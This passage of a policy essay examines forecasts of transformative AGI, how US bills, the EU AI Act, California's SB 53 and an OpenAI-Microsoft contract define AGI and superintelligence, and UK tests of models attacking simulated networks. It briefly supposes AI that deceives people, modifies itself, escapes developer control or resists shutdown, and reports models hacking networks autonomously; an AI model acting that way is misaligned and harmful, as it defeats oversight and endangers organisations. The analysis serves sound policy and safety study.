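| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by economic depression | 95% |

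The steps for cost, robots and mass production matter because of how Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define transformative AGI. They say that a machine as intelligent as a person, which wrote best-selling books and advised governments, would not count if it were too expensive to run widely. Most people would call such a machine AGI, and many would be alarmed by it. The probabilities of these three steps multiply to 4.4 per cent. Without them, the remaining seven steps give about 9 per cent, more than twenty times the published figure. This recalculation is rough, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the risks of war and regulation for a world on its way to transformative AGI. They gave the algorithms step alone a 60 per cent chance.

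Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities nearly always produces a small number. For ten steps to give even odds, each would have to be about 93 per cent likely. They reply that they allowed for links between the steps and did not assume any particular technology. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but the result is still sensitive to each estimate.

The 16 per cent probability that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give to the step on running costs now looks too low. They expected hardware to become at most about a hundred times more cost-efficient within 15 years. Genewein and colleagues report that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen at least fivefold a year since 2023, through better algorithms and competition as well as better hardware. At that rate, a hundredfold fall takes less than three years. These prices are for abilities that models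 already have, so they do not show what an AGI would cost. Even if the probability for this step rose to 50 per cent, the overall probability would reach only about 1.2 per cent.

The expert panel's answers imply a 20 to 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2043. That is at least fifty times the 0.4 per cent estimate, but the panel's definition of AGI does not require robots or widespread use, and it allows AGI to cost five times as much as a human worker.

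## How laws and proposals define AGI and superintelligence

Forecasters who leave "AGI" undefined risk an argument over who was right, but a bad legal definition may send people to prison for building something nobody meant to ban, or fail to cover the systems people feared. Two US Senate bills use nearly the same words, about machines that "match or exceed" people at most tasks, but one uses them to define AGI and the other uses them as part of its definition of superintelligence. The laws on advanced AI already in force in the European Union and California use neither term.

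### One phrase, two labels

Senator Mike Rounds introduced *S. 2604* in the U.S. Senate in July 2025. The bill would have required the Department of Defense to set up a steering committee on AGI. It defines AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems designed for specific tasks. This is close to the ordinary meaning of AGI, except for the word "potential". The bill does not make clear whether "potential" means that a system can already do these tasks or that it could after, for example, another year of training.

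Congress put a revised version into the annual defence act, which became law on 18 December 2025. The full text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), still mentions AGI but no longer defines it. It defines only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem". The committee must prepare policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve" AGI.

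The missing definition does little harm, because the section only assigns work to officials. They can plan for systems stronger than GPT-6 Astra without agreeing whether Astra is an AGI, and no company can violate the section by building an AGI. The section's weaknesses are practical, and Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the committee has no staff or budget of its own. By 30 June 2026, three months after the deadline for setting up the committee, nothing public showed whether the department had set it up. A report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027.

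The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S.2938, defines superintelligence. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it two months after Rounds's bill, and it went to the Commerce Committee but has not become law. To count as superintelligence under S.2938, an AI must be able to work by itself for long periods, reach a certain level of cognitive performance, and have the potential to change itself in ways that escape human control. LegisLetter's public summary, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, gives the required level as matching or exceeding human cognition across most domains, which is almost exactly what S.2604 calls AGI. The other two conditions concern independence and control, and a system could meet both without being smarter than a person.

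Congress Docket, another website that summarises bills, describes the same condition as "superhuman cognitive performance across domains". This is a much higher standard, so someone who read only that summary would think the bill's definition is far narrower than it is.

The confusion matters less than it might, because a developer's duties under S.2938 don't depend on the label. They apply to developers of "advanced" systems, meaning those that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or a hundred trillion trillion additions and multiplications. These developers would have to let the Department of Energy test their systems, and hand over code and training data on request. A developer that refused could not deploy the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would use the results to advise Congress on how close AI is to superintelligence and what the government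 could do about it, including nationalisation.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in a summary dated 3 September 2026, would ban anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, with prison as a penalty. The summary defines the term in two ways. The first is a system whose mental abilities "match or exceed" those of people across "a broad range" of fields or tasks, or which someone could easily modify to have such abilities. The second is a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

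The first meaning includes human-level AGI, because a machine only has to match people to qualify. "A broad range" is also a lower requirement than the "virtually all" tasks in most research definitions of superintelligence. The second meaning describes the outcome the sponsors fear and doesn't refer to human-level ability. Nobody can safely test whether a system meets it by letting the system try to cause that outcome.

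The sponsors described a stricter test the same day. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* quotes a post on X in which Sanders wrote of "an artificial mind smarter than any human". A machine as able as an average adult would meet the summary's test but not these two. OpenAI also released Astra that day, and under the summary's wording, Greg Brockman's remark that it might qualify as AGI could have been used as evidence against the company.

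Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on 23 September, and its full text is now public as S.5493. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the text applies to a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". If the drafters dropped "match", a machine that only equals people no longer falls under this part of the ban. But both accounts are paraphrases, and Sanders's own office had already shortened "match or exceed" to "surpass", so they are weak evidence of a change. Neither wording specifies which humans the machine has to beat, and a model that outperforms the average adult in most domains may still do worse than a specialist in every one of them.

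The bill also contains a wider ban that does not depend on this definition. It would prohibit any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of the six listed traits, quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include bypassing restrictions to hack into computers and, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), deceiving humans, modifying the system's own functions, and giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nobody would be allowed to develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company.

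Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, bases its main objection on the sponsors' September press release, which said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". If that is true, the bill would ban models already in use. Whether AI "greatly" accelerates research is debatable. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI's use in research, and a court might or might not consider that great acceleration. But as Reason observes, a prosecutor who proved automation would not also have to prove great acceleration. The penalties, up to 20 years in prison in some cases, cover reckless as well as intentional violations, so a company could not safely guess what the traits mean.

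Alongside these permanent bans, the bill would pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and like S.2938 it will lapse in January 2027 unless passed by then. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone. The new bill would have to define that phrase, because according to Reason the present bill uses it once without explaining it.

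### A campaign statement and a draft treaty

The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised, sets a far higher threshold. Its introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which matches the usual research meaning and excludes human-level AGI. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably.

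The material around the Statement uses terms less consistently. Ammon News' *Wozniak, Branson, and Hundreds Urge Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* quotes a warning from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that AI could surpass most individuals at most cognitive tasks within a few years. Such a system would be an AGI, perhaps a strong one, but the Statement's proposed prohibition would not cover it. An accompanying survey of 2,000 American adults asked about "superhuman AI", a phrase that could also describe a chess program. Most respondents thought nobody should create it until it is proven safe or controllable.

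The Statement has no legal force, so its definition doesn't need to be one that a regulator could apply in advance. A regulator could show that a system outperforms everyone at nearly everything only after somebody had built it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defines the superintelligence it aims to prevent as "AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". To avoid the problem of testing for this, its draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, whatever the resulting model could do. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drew up. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills introduced by individual members rather than the government very rarely become law.

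| Text | Label | Performance against people | Range of tasks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S.2604 | AGI | Potential to match or exceed | Most cognitive tasks | Bill; Congress enacted section 1535 instead |
| Section 1535 | AGI | Not defined | Not defined | Law |
| S.2938 | Superintelligence | Match or exceed | Most domains, with autonomy and self-modification | Bill |
| Sanders-Casar summary | Superintelligence | Match or exceed | A broad range | Replaced by the bill |
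| Sanders-Casar bill, in press accounts | Superintelligence | Exceed | Most domains or tasks | Bill |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Superintelligence | Significantly outperform everyone | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Campaign statement |
| Draft treaty | Superintelligence | Smarter than humans | All cognitive tasks | Research proposal |

### Laws that avoid both labels

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI" models, which it defines as models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The definition does not compare them with people. The European Commission's guidelines add a rough numerical test. A model probably qualifies if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

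Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The American bills use the same phrase, but here the comparison is with other models. This is easier to apply because regulators can test those models, and the standard rises automatically as the technology improves. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training exceeds 10^25 operations. A developer can try to show otherwise, and the Commission can designate a model below this threshold. The duties have applied since August 2025.

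California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier" models, which are trained on broad data, designed for general use and trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework. The framework must address catastrophic risks from specific capabilities, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping the developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses similar computing and revenue thresholds.

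A developer can estimate a training run's total before starting it, which is the main attraction of such limits. For a typical language model, the number of operations is about six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal numbers) times the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

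6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is almost four times the limit in the AI Act and in the Sanders-Casar pause, but well under half the limit in SB 53 and S.2938. The model therefore counts as "advanced" under one American bill but not under another, although newer models far surpass it.

The total computing used is only a rough guide to a model's ability, and it gets rougher with time. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same result to a third each year, as DeepMind's researchers estimate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need only about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. An equally capable model would then fall below California's limit. Under California's revenue test, a company that had raised billions to build superintelligence but had nothing to sell yet would escape the heaviest duties.

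### AGI as a term in a contract

OpenAI and Microsoft gave AGI a legal role years before any of these bills. Their partnership originally excluded AGI from the technology Microsoft could use, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. The board was to apply the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had also agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. OpenAI might meet that test with a narrow system that was very good at trading shares, or miss it with a very capable one that it gave away.

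In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI. The panel's confirmation would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, but Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models built after AGI. In April 2026 the companies revised the terms again, so that the payments run until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. Brockman's remarks about Astra in September therefore did not affect the payments.

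A vague term is less of a problem in a contract than in a criminal law. Two companies can name someone to decide a dispute, and they mostly risk losing money. People who face prison need to know beforehand what they are forbidden to build, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to make this clear.

### Four systems under eight tests

The table applies the main definitions to Stockfish, to a current frontier language model, to a model that designs biological sequences, and to a network of specialised services that together do most jobs, much as Drexler imagined. A system marked "caught" meets the definition but would not necessarily be banned, since several of these texts require only testing or disclosure.

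| Test | Chess engine | Frontier language model | Biological design tool | Network of services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S.2604: AGI | Missed | Unclear | Missed | Unclear |
| S.2938: superintelligence | Missed | Unclear | Missed | Unclear |
| S.2938: over 10^26 operations | Missed | Caught if training passed the limit | Missed at present sizes | Missed unless one model passes the limit |
| Sanders-Casar summary: "match or exceed" | Missed | Probably caught | Missed | Unclear |
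| Sanders-Casar bill: precursor traits | Missed | Caught, on the sponsors' account | Caught if it helps design weapons | Caught if one service automates AI research |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| EU: general-purpose model | Missed | Caught | Missed | Only general models inside it |
| SB 53 and RAISE: frontier model | Missed | Caught if training passed the limit | Missed | Only models inside it that pass the limit |

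Every text correctly excludes chess engines. They are superhuman at chess, but each definition requires breadth, a great deal of computing or a dangerous ability.

The language model is hard to classify because its abilities are uneven. Whether it matches people at "most" cognitive tasks depends on how one divides and counts the tasks, and on which people it is compared with. Chen and colleagues would probably say the best models meet the definition in S.2604, while Marcus would say they do not. The same experts could also disagree about whether the models meet the conditions on autonomy and self-modification that S.2938 adds. The summary's "broad range" is easier to satisfy, since law, medicine, programming and mathematics are already a fairly broad range.

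The network is hard to cover because most of these texts apply to one system at a time. S.2938 defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool". Suppose a company runs 200 services, each of which took 10^24 operations to train. Together they took 2 × 10^26, twice the limit, but each took only 1% of it. S.2604 refers to "systems" in the plural, which might include the network, but it excludes narrow systems designed for specific tasks, and every service in the network is one of those. Drafters could count services together when one company runs them and a program passes work between them. They would have to word this carefully, or the rule would also cover any office that uses several AI products.

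The Statement also excludes the network, but for a better reason. It defines superintelligence as far outperforming everyone at nearly everything, and the network does most jobs only adequately, though that might be enough to put a large part of the population out of work.

### What goes wrong when the terms merge

The Sanders-Casar bill is wider than its title, which suggests a ban on machines that do not exist yet. By the sponsors' own description of current models, the precursor list bans those too, and because the bill forbids possession, it could apply to someone who had only downloaded one. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. But a model that helps design medicines may also be able to help design toxins, and such "uplift" could be enough to ban it. Some voters may want a ban this wide, but the title should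 make its scope clear to them.

The opposite mistake is to leave out a dangerous system because it is narrow. Sanders's office cites the use of AI to create new viruses as a reason for the bill. In 2025 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo, a family of models trained on DNA, to design working viruses that infect only bacteria. Evo cannot hold a conversation, so it is too narrow for the European definition. Evo 2 took about 2 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below the American limits. The precursor list is the only test in the table that could cover such a tool.

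Another way to close the gap is to set a lower threshold for this kind of model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set its general reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, but used 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 would have exceeded the second threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A law can also use the wrong criterion by equating danger with human likeness. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, a page from the office of Representative Brad Sherman, presents his bill about the possibility that AI will become a "creature" and "self-aware, with its own ambitions and objectives". No one has an agreed test for self-awareness in a machine, so a rule that covered only self-aware AI might never apply to anything. A system could also break into a power grid or help make a weapon without being self-aware. The same page mentions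 deliberate deception and cheating, which would be much better triggers because researchers can observe them.

Merging the terms can also weaken arguments against a ban. Baum and Villasenor (2023) begin their Brookings Institution commentary, *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence?*, by saying that AGI refers to "a superintelligent AI recognizable from science fiction". They then list four definitions of AGI and note that only OpenAI's requires a machine to outperform people. They conclude that banning AGI would be bad policy, and give the example of a teaching system that can detect whether a pupil has understood. Such a system would not need superintelligence, and might not even need general intelligence. The example is a fair objection to banning everything that could be called AGI, but not to banning only machines far more capable than any human.

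Roll Call reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". If people adopted this usage, a ban on superintelligence would sound like a ban on all AI.

### The case for a broad definition

The best argument for the drafters' broad definition is that it is safer than one that takes effect too late. If a ban covered only systems that far outperform everyone, a regulator could not act until such a system existed, and by then it might be able to resist or mislead the people trying to shut it down. The interval after weak AGI could also be short. The Metaculus forecast gives a 25% chance that it will be less than about eight months, which is little time to write rules and hire inspectors. A model could also cross the threshold suddenly if an engineer added the one ability it lacked,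 a case covered by the summary's clause about systems that someone could "easily" modify.

A law that is too broad may also be easier to correct than one that is too narrow. If a broad law stops a harmless system, people lose its benefits for a while, but Congress can amend the law. If a narrow law allows a superintelligence and the sponsors are right about the danger, there may be no chance to correct the mistake.

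This is a good argument for a safety margin. Drink-driving laws have one too, setting the limit below the point at which most drivers lose control. But a margin has to leave some room between what is allowed today and what is forbidden, and a list of precursors that includes the ability to deceive humans leaves almost none. The argument also does not depend on using one word for both human-level and superhuman machines. A law could restrict AGI under its own name, with lighter penalties, and reserve the permanent ban and prison terms for superintelligence.

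The Sanders-Casar bill already contains most of what such a law would need. Its pause applies from 10^25 operations, well before anyone has to decide whether a model matches people, and the charters would continue the supervision afterwards. The drafters could therefore limit the permanent ban to machines far beyond human ability, or to specific dangerous capabilities with a stated level for each, and still act early. If they are concerned that a future department could grant charters too freely, they could write the conditions for a charter into the law.

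## Should policy use these distinctions if general AI is far off?

Legislators would still have reason to care what "AGI" and "superintelligence" mean if general AI were decades away, with no system competent across most cognitive tasks before about 2050. AI can do serious harm long before it is general, and rules written with these distinctions in mind can deal with that harm without waiting for AGI. However, such a long timeline would weaken the case for detailed rules about superintelligence itself.

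### Who still expects a long wait

Many people in the field reject the assumption that general AI is far off. Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, and forecasters on Metaculus expect it around 2030. The median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for slow change in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI, like electricity and the internet, will take decades to spread, because companies have to turn new methods into products and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Change is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. For example, the hospital software company Epic built a sepsis prediction tool that seemed accurate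 in the company's own tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals the tool missed two-thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study which found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

This is evidence that the effects will be slow, not that AGI will arrive late. But Narayanan and Kapoor also question the concepts of AGI and superintelligence. Once machines do a task cheaply, it loses economic value and people move on to other work, so an AGI defined by economically valuable tasks keeps getting further away. That is a fair criticism of OpenAI's definition, but it does not apply to a fixed list of abilities such as the one Hendrycks and colleagues use. Narayanan and Kapoor also call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

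Someone can expect AI to change the economy slowly and still think it is dangerous. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson discussed Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and agreed with them about jobs, but he was much more worried than they were about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* and concede that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

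### Institutions take years to build

One reason to start early is that governments need people who can test advanced AI, and hiring and training them takes time. Britain established its AI Security Institute in 2023. The institute says it had begun testing models before their release by February 2024, and it published its first technical results that May. Around February 2026, it reported how seven language models had performed in attacks on entire simulated networks. A country that started from nothing on the day a dangerous system appeared might therefore need two years or more to measure what the system could do. The delay could be somewhat shorter than Britain's, because the institute has published many of its tools and there was little point in testing early models on such hard tasks.

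Starting early is difficult because nobody knows what form the technology will take. This is half of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when it is new but hard to change by the time its effects are clear. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that regulation tends to lock in the categories in use when it is written. For example, a law might classify insurance as "high-risk", although AI in insurance ranges from deciding claims to reading scanned forms. A law that recognises only "fully automated" and "not fully automated" decisions would discourage people from inventing better ways to supervise machines. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but could not have predicted computers.

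The objection is much stronger against detailed rules than against building expertise. A testing institute can replace tests as they become outdated, as this one had to. It used a simulation called The Last Ones to measure how well models could attack a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, and the institute has since built a series of harder simulations. Individual tests may last only months, so a government preparing for a distant AGI should not expect today's tests to be useful when it arrives. But the government would still have trained staff, secure computers and established ways of getting access to companies' models.

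### The UK's cyber tests

Harm also does not require AGI. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, covers the hardest of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. The abstract of the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the range's designers considered how attackers might get in, reviewed the network's security and did not deliberately leave a way through. Both Astra models broke in on every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only months earlier, never broke in.

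| Model | Simulated network | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | The Last Ones: small and weakly defended | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy: stronger security, no planted route | None |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. It also cautions that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the model a head start. The result therefore does not show that a criminal could use the public version to break into a well-guarded company. The improvement since April is still large, because the later models had a harder network to attack and succeeded every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber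 test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to reassess their resilience. The NCSC's own response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), says that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

If general AI is decades away, Astra is not an AGI, yet it can still break into a network. Some people think Astra is an AGI, but the network is just as badly compromised on either view. A rule about breaking into networks would cover Astra in both cases, whereas a rule about AGI would cover it only if the rule's supporters won the argument over what counts as AGI.

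Astra is still a poor example of a *narrow* danger, because it is very broad. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that, after an earlier round of tests, the institute concluded that cyber ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. Breadth can therefore be a useful warning sign, and regulators have reason to look first at large general-purpose models. Biological design tools such as Evo are better evidence that a narrow system can be dangerous. The AI Security Institute reported in October that removing hazardous data from the training of protein models was an effective safeguard, but that further training might undo it. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that if people are specialised and still achieve a great deal, a machine does not have to be general to be powerful.

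### Are these ordinary risks?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI can help attackers, but they think societies can handle this much as they handled earlier computer threats. Their main example is software that finds security flaws. One kind, the fuzzer, feeds a program huge numbers of strange inputs to see which make it crash. Another, symbolic execution, treats the inputs as unknowns, as in algebra, and works out which values would trigger a flaw. Their 2026 essay says such tools have been "superhuman" for years and freely available to criminals. Even so, it says, they have become mainly defensive, because software makers use them too and know their own systems better than attackers do.

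They therefore prefer resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, to restrictions on who may have powerful models. AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons, and rivals can copy a new ability within months. Measurements by the UK's AI Security Institute support this. In July 2026, the institute found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. If the newer gap also applied to GPT-6 Astra, released in September, a comparable open model would appear between January and April 2027. The institute cautions that the four-to-seven-month gap does not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps.

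The comparison with fuzzers covers only part of what Astra did. After a fuzzer finds a flaw, a skilled person still has to work out how to exploit it, get deeper into the network and reach something valuable, whereas Astra did all of this itself. Defenders may also be slower to benefit this time. In Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, David Chismon of the NCSC says that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes a stranger's server, but a hospital that lets an agent change its own systems could harm patients.

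By November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers mostly combined widely available hacking software with cheap open models, but the agency said none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Three weeks earlier, its chief executive, Richard Horne, had said the danger came from old vulnerabilities that people had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now find on an enormous scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

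Narayanan and Kapoor's proposed remedy is more convincing than their optimism about defenders. They recommend funding AI-assisted security tests of schools, hospitals and power grids, which lack the money and staff of technology companies. If attackers use old weaknesses, fixing those weaknesses helps, whatever kind of AI finds them. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a smooth transition, and they admit that earlier ones weren't smooth either, since 15-year-olds once brought down major websites. None of this counts against distinguishing the terms. They object to treating AI as a humanlike or superintelligent agent, and a regulator who wants to avoid that mistake has to be able to tell a dangerous ability from a humanlike one.

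### Waiting for a machine that resembles us

Governments that expect danger to come from a humanlike machine may overlook a powerful one that is very unlike a person, as Schneider warns about savant systems. The models of the last two years show that human likeness would be a poor warning sign. GPT-4.5 convinced most judges in a Turing test that it was human, so a government relying on that test would have raised the alarm too early to be informative, long before models could attack Zero Energy. A government waiting for strict AGI would have raised no alarm for Astra, the system that mattered, because Astra is conspicuously better than people at some tasks.

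A critic could answer that governments already spend too much time worrying about machines that do not exist. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, O'Shaughnessy (2023) tells leaders to ask whether concern about superintelligence is taking resources from known problems, justifying policies with serious drawbacks, or keeping important people out of the debate. His example of the first is the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023, which covered only models more powerful than any then available and so placed few requirements on products already on sale. For the second, he cites requiring a licence before training, which would make it hard for small companies and open-source developers to compete. For the third, he cites treating AI as a matter of national security, which moves decisions to meetings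 that civil rights groups cannot attend.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) makes a more political version of the charge. "Deep hype" promises a transformation of civilisation at some indefinite date, so nobody can show that the promise is false. It can therefore keep attracting money and attention for years, whereas ordinary hype fails when a product disappoints its buyers. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that this serves investors and company leaders who want to present themselves as guardians of humanity's future and democratic regulation as obsolete.

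The argument explains well why a vague definition of AGI is useful to people raising money, but it is weaker against precise definitions, which make promises easier to check. If a company says it will build AGI, the public can ask which tasks the system will do, how well, and compared with whom. An outside institute can test now whether a model can break into a hardened network.

Some of the factual grounds are also out of date. O'Shaughnessy wrote in 2023 that AI systems could not cope with unfamiliar events, but Astra now learns unfamiliar games efficiently. He also criticised Britain's decision to centre its 2023 summit on "safety", a word he associated with fears of superintelligence. Britain established the AI Security Institute that year, and it has since provided evidence about present dangers. Its published work also covers fraud, child sexual abuse material, chatbots' advice to voters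 and productivity at work. One institute can evidently study both present and future problems, though this does not show what else the government might have done with the money.

O'Shaughnessy's point about limited attention is harder to answer. A legislature that spends a year debating the definition of superintelligence has less time for privacy or wages, even if the definition is good. If general AI is far off, legislators should prioritize work that also helps with present harms.

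### When acting early is worth the cost

A simple model helps to show how the value of an early rule depends on its aim. Let p be the chance that a dangerous system arrives before a government that waited could have rules ready. B is the loss that a well-aimed early rule would avoid, C is the cost of the rule, and q is the chance that the rule targets the wrong kind of system and so does no good. Acting early is worth it if

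(1 − q) · p · B > C

If p = 0.1, B = 100 and C = 4, with B and C in the same unit, then a q of 0.5 gives an expected benefit of 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5, which is more than the rule's cost of 4. If q is 0.7, the expected benefit is 3, and the rule is not worth its cost. Better definitions are one way to lower q. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.5 here adds 2 to the expected benefit, half the rule's cost.

A rule at least breaks even if q is no higher than 1 − C/(p · B). With B and C unchanged, this limit falls quickly as the system becomes less likely to arrive early.

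| Chance of early arrival (p) | Rule pays if the chance of a wrong target (q) is below |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 0.02 | Never |

The further off general AI is, therefore, the better aimed an early rule about it has to be to be worth having, and beyond some point no definition is good enough. At p = 0.02, even a perfectly aimed rule brings an expected benefit of 2 for a cost of 4. But p depends on which system the rule is about. Models that can attack a network already exist, so p is 1 for a rule about that ability. Even if the avoidable loss is only 10, a tenth as large as before, the rule's expected benefit exceeds its cost as long as q is below 0.6. This calculation holds even if AGI is fifty years away.

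Narayanan and Kapoor reject the use of such calculations to set AI policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. Nobody has comparable data or rules for estimating p, and forecasters' estimates of AI risk often differ by a factor of ten or more. In the first example, with q at 0.5, a forecaster who puts p at 0.01 gets a benefit of 0.5, and one who puts it at 0.5 gets 25. The formula can't be used to determine which of them is right. It is more useful for finding out what two people disagree about. One may doubt that the system is coming, while the other doubts that the rule would catch it.

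A badly aimed rule could do harm as well as waste its cost, but the model counts only the wasted cost. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would leave many products dependent on the same AI model, so one flaw could affect them all. If a badly aimed rule does harm H, the expected benefit falls by q · H. With q = 0.5 and H = 3, the benefit in the first example drops from 5 to 3.5, which is less than the rule's cost.

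Waiting can also have value. Suppose a two-year delay would teach legislators enough to reduce q from 0.7 to 0.4, but would lower the chance that the system arrives in the useful period from 0.1 to 0.08, because it might arrive during the delay. The expected benefit would then be 0.6 × 0.08 × 100 = 4.8, so a rule that was not worth passing today would be worth passing in two years. The costs and benefits also fall on different people, and some costs are hard to put in the same unit. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how anyone would put a value on a restriction on freedom that rests on beliefs many citizens reasonably reject.

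### Three ways to write the rules

Legislators can tie a rule to a label such as AGI, tie it to a specific ability, or choose measures that are useful no matter when AGI arrives. The definitions must meet very different requirements under each option.

| Design | Example | What it needs from the definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Label | A ban on superintelligence | Which people the system must beat, by how much and at which tasks |
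| Capability threshold | Extra safeguards for a model that can attack hardened networks | A definition of the ability and a test for it; no definition of AGI |
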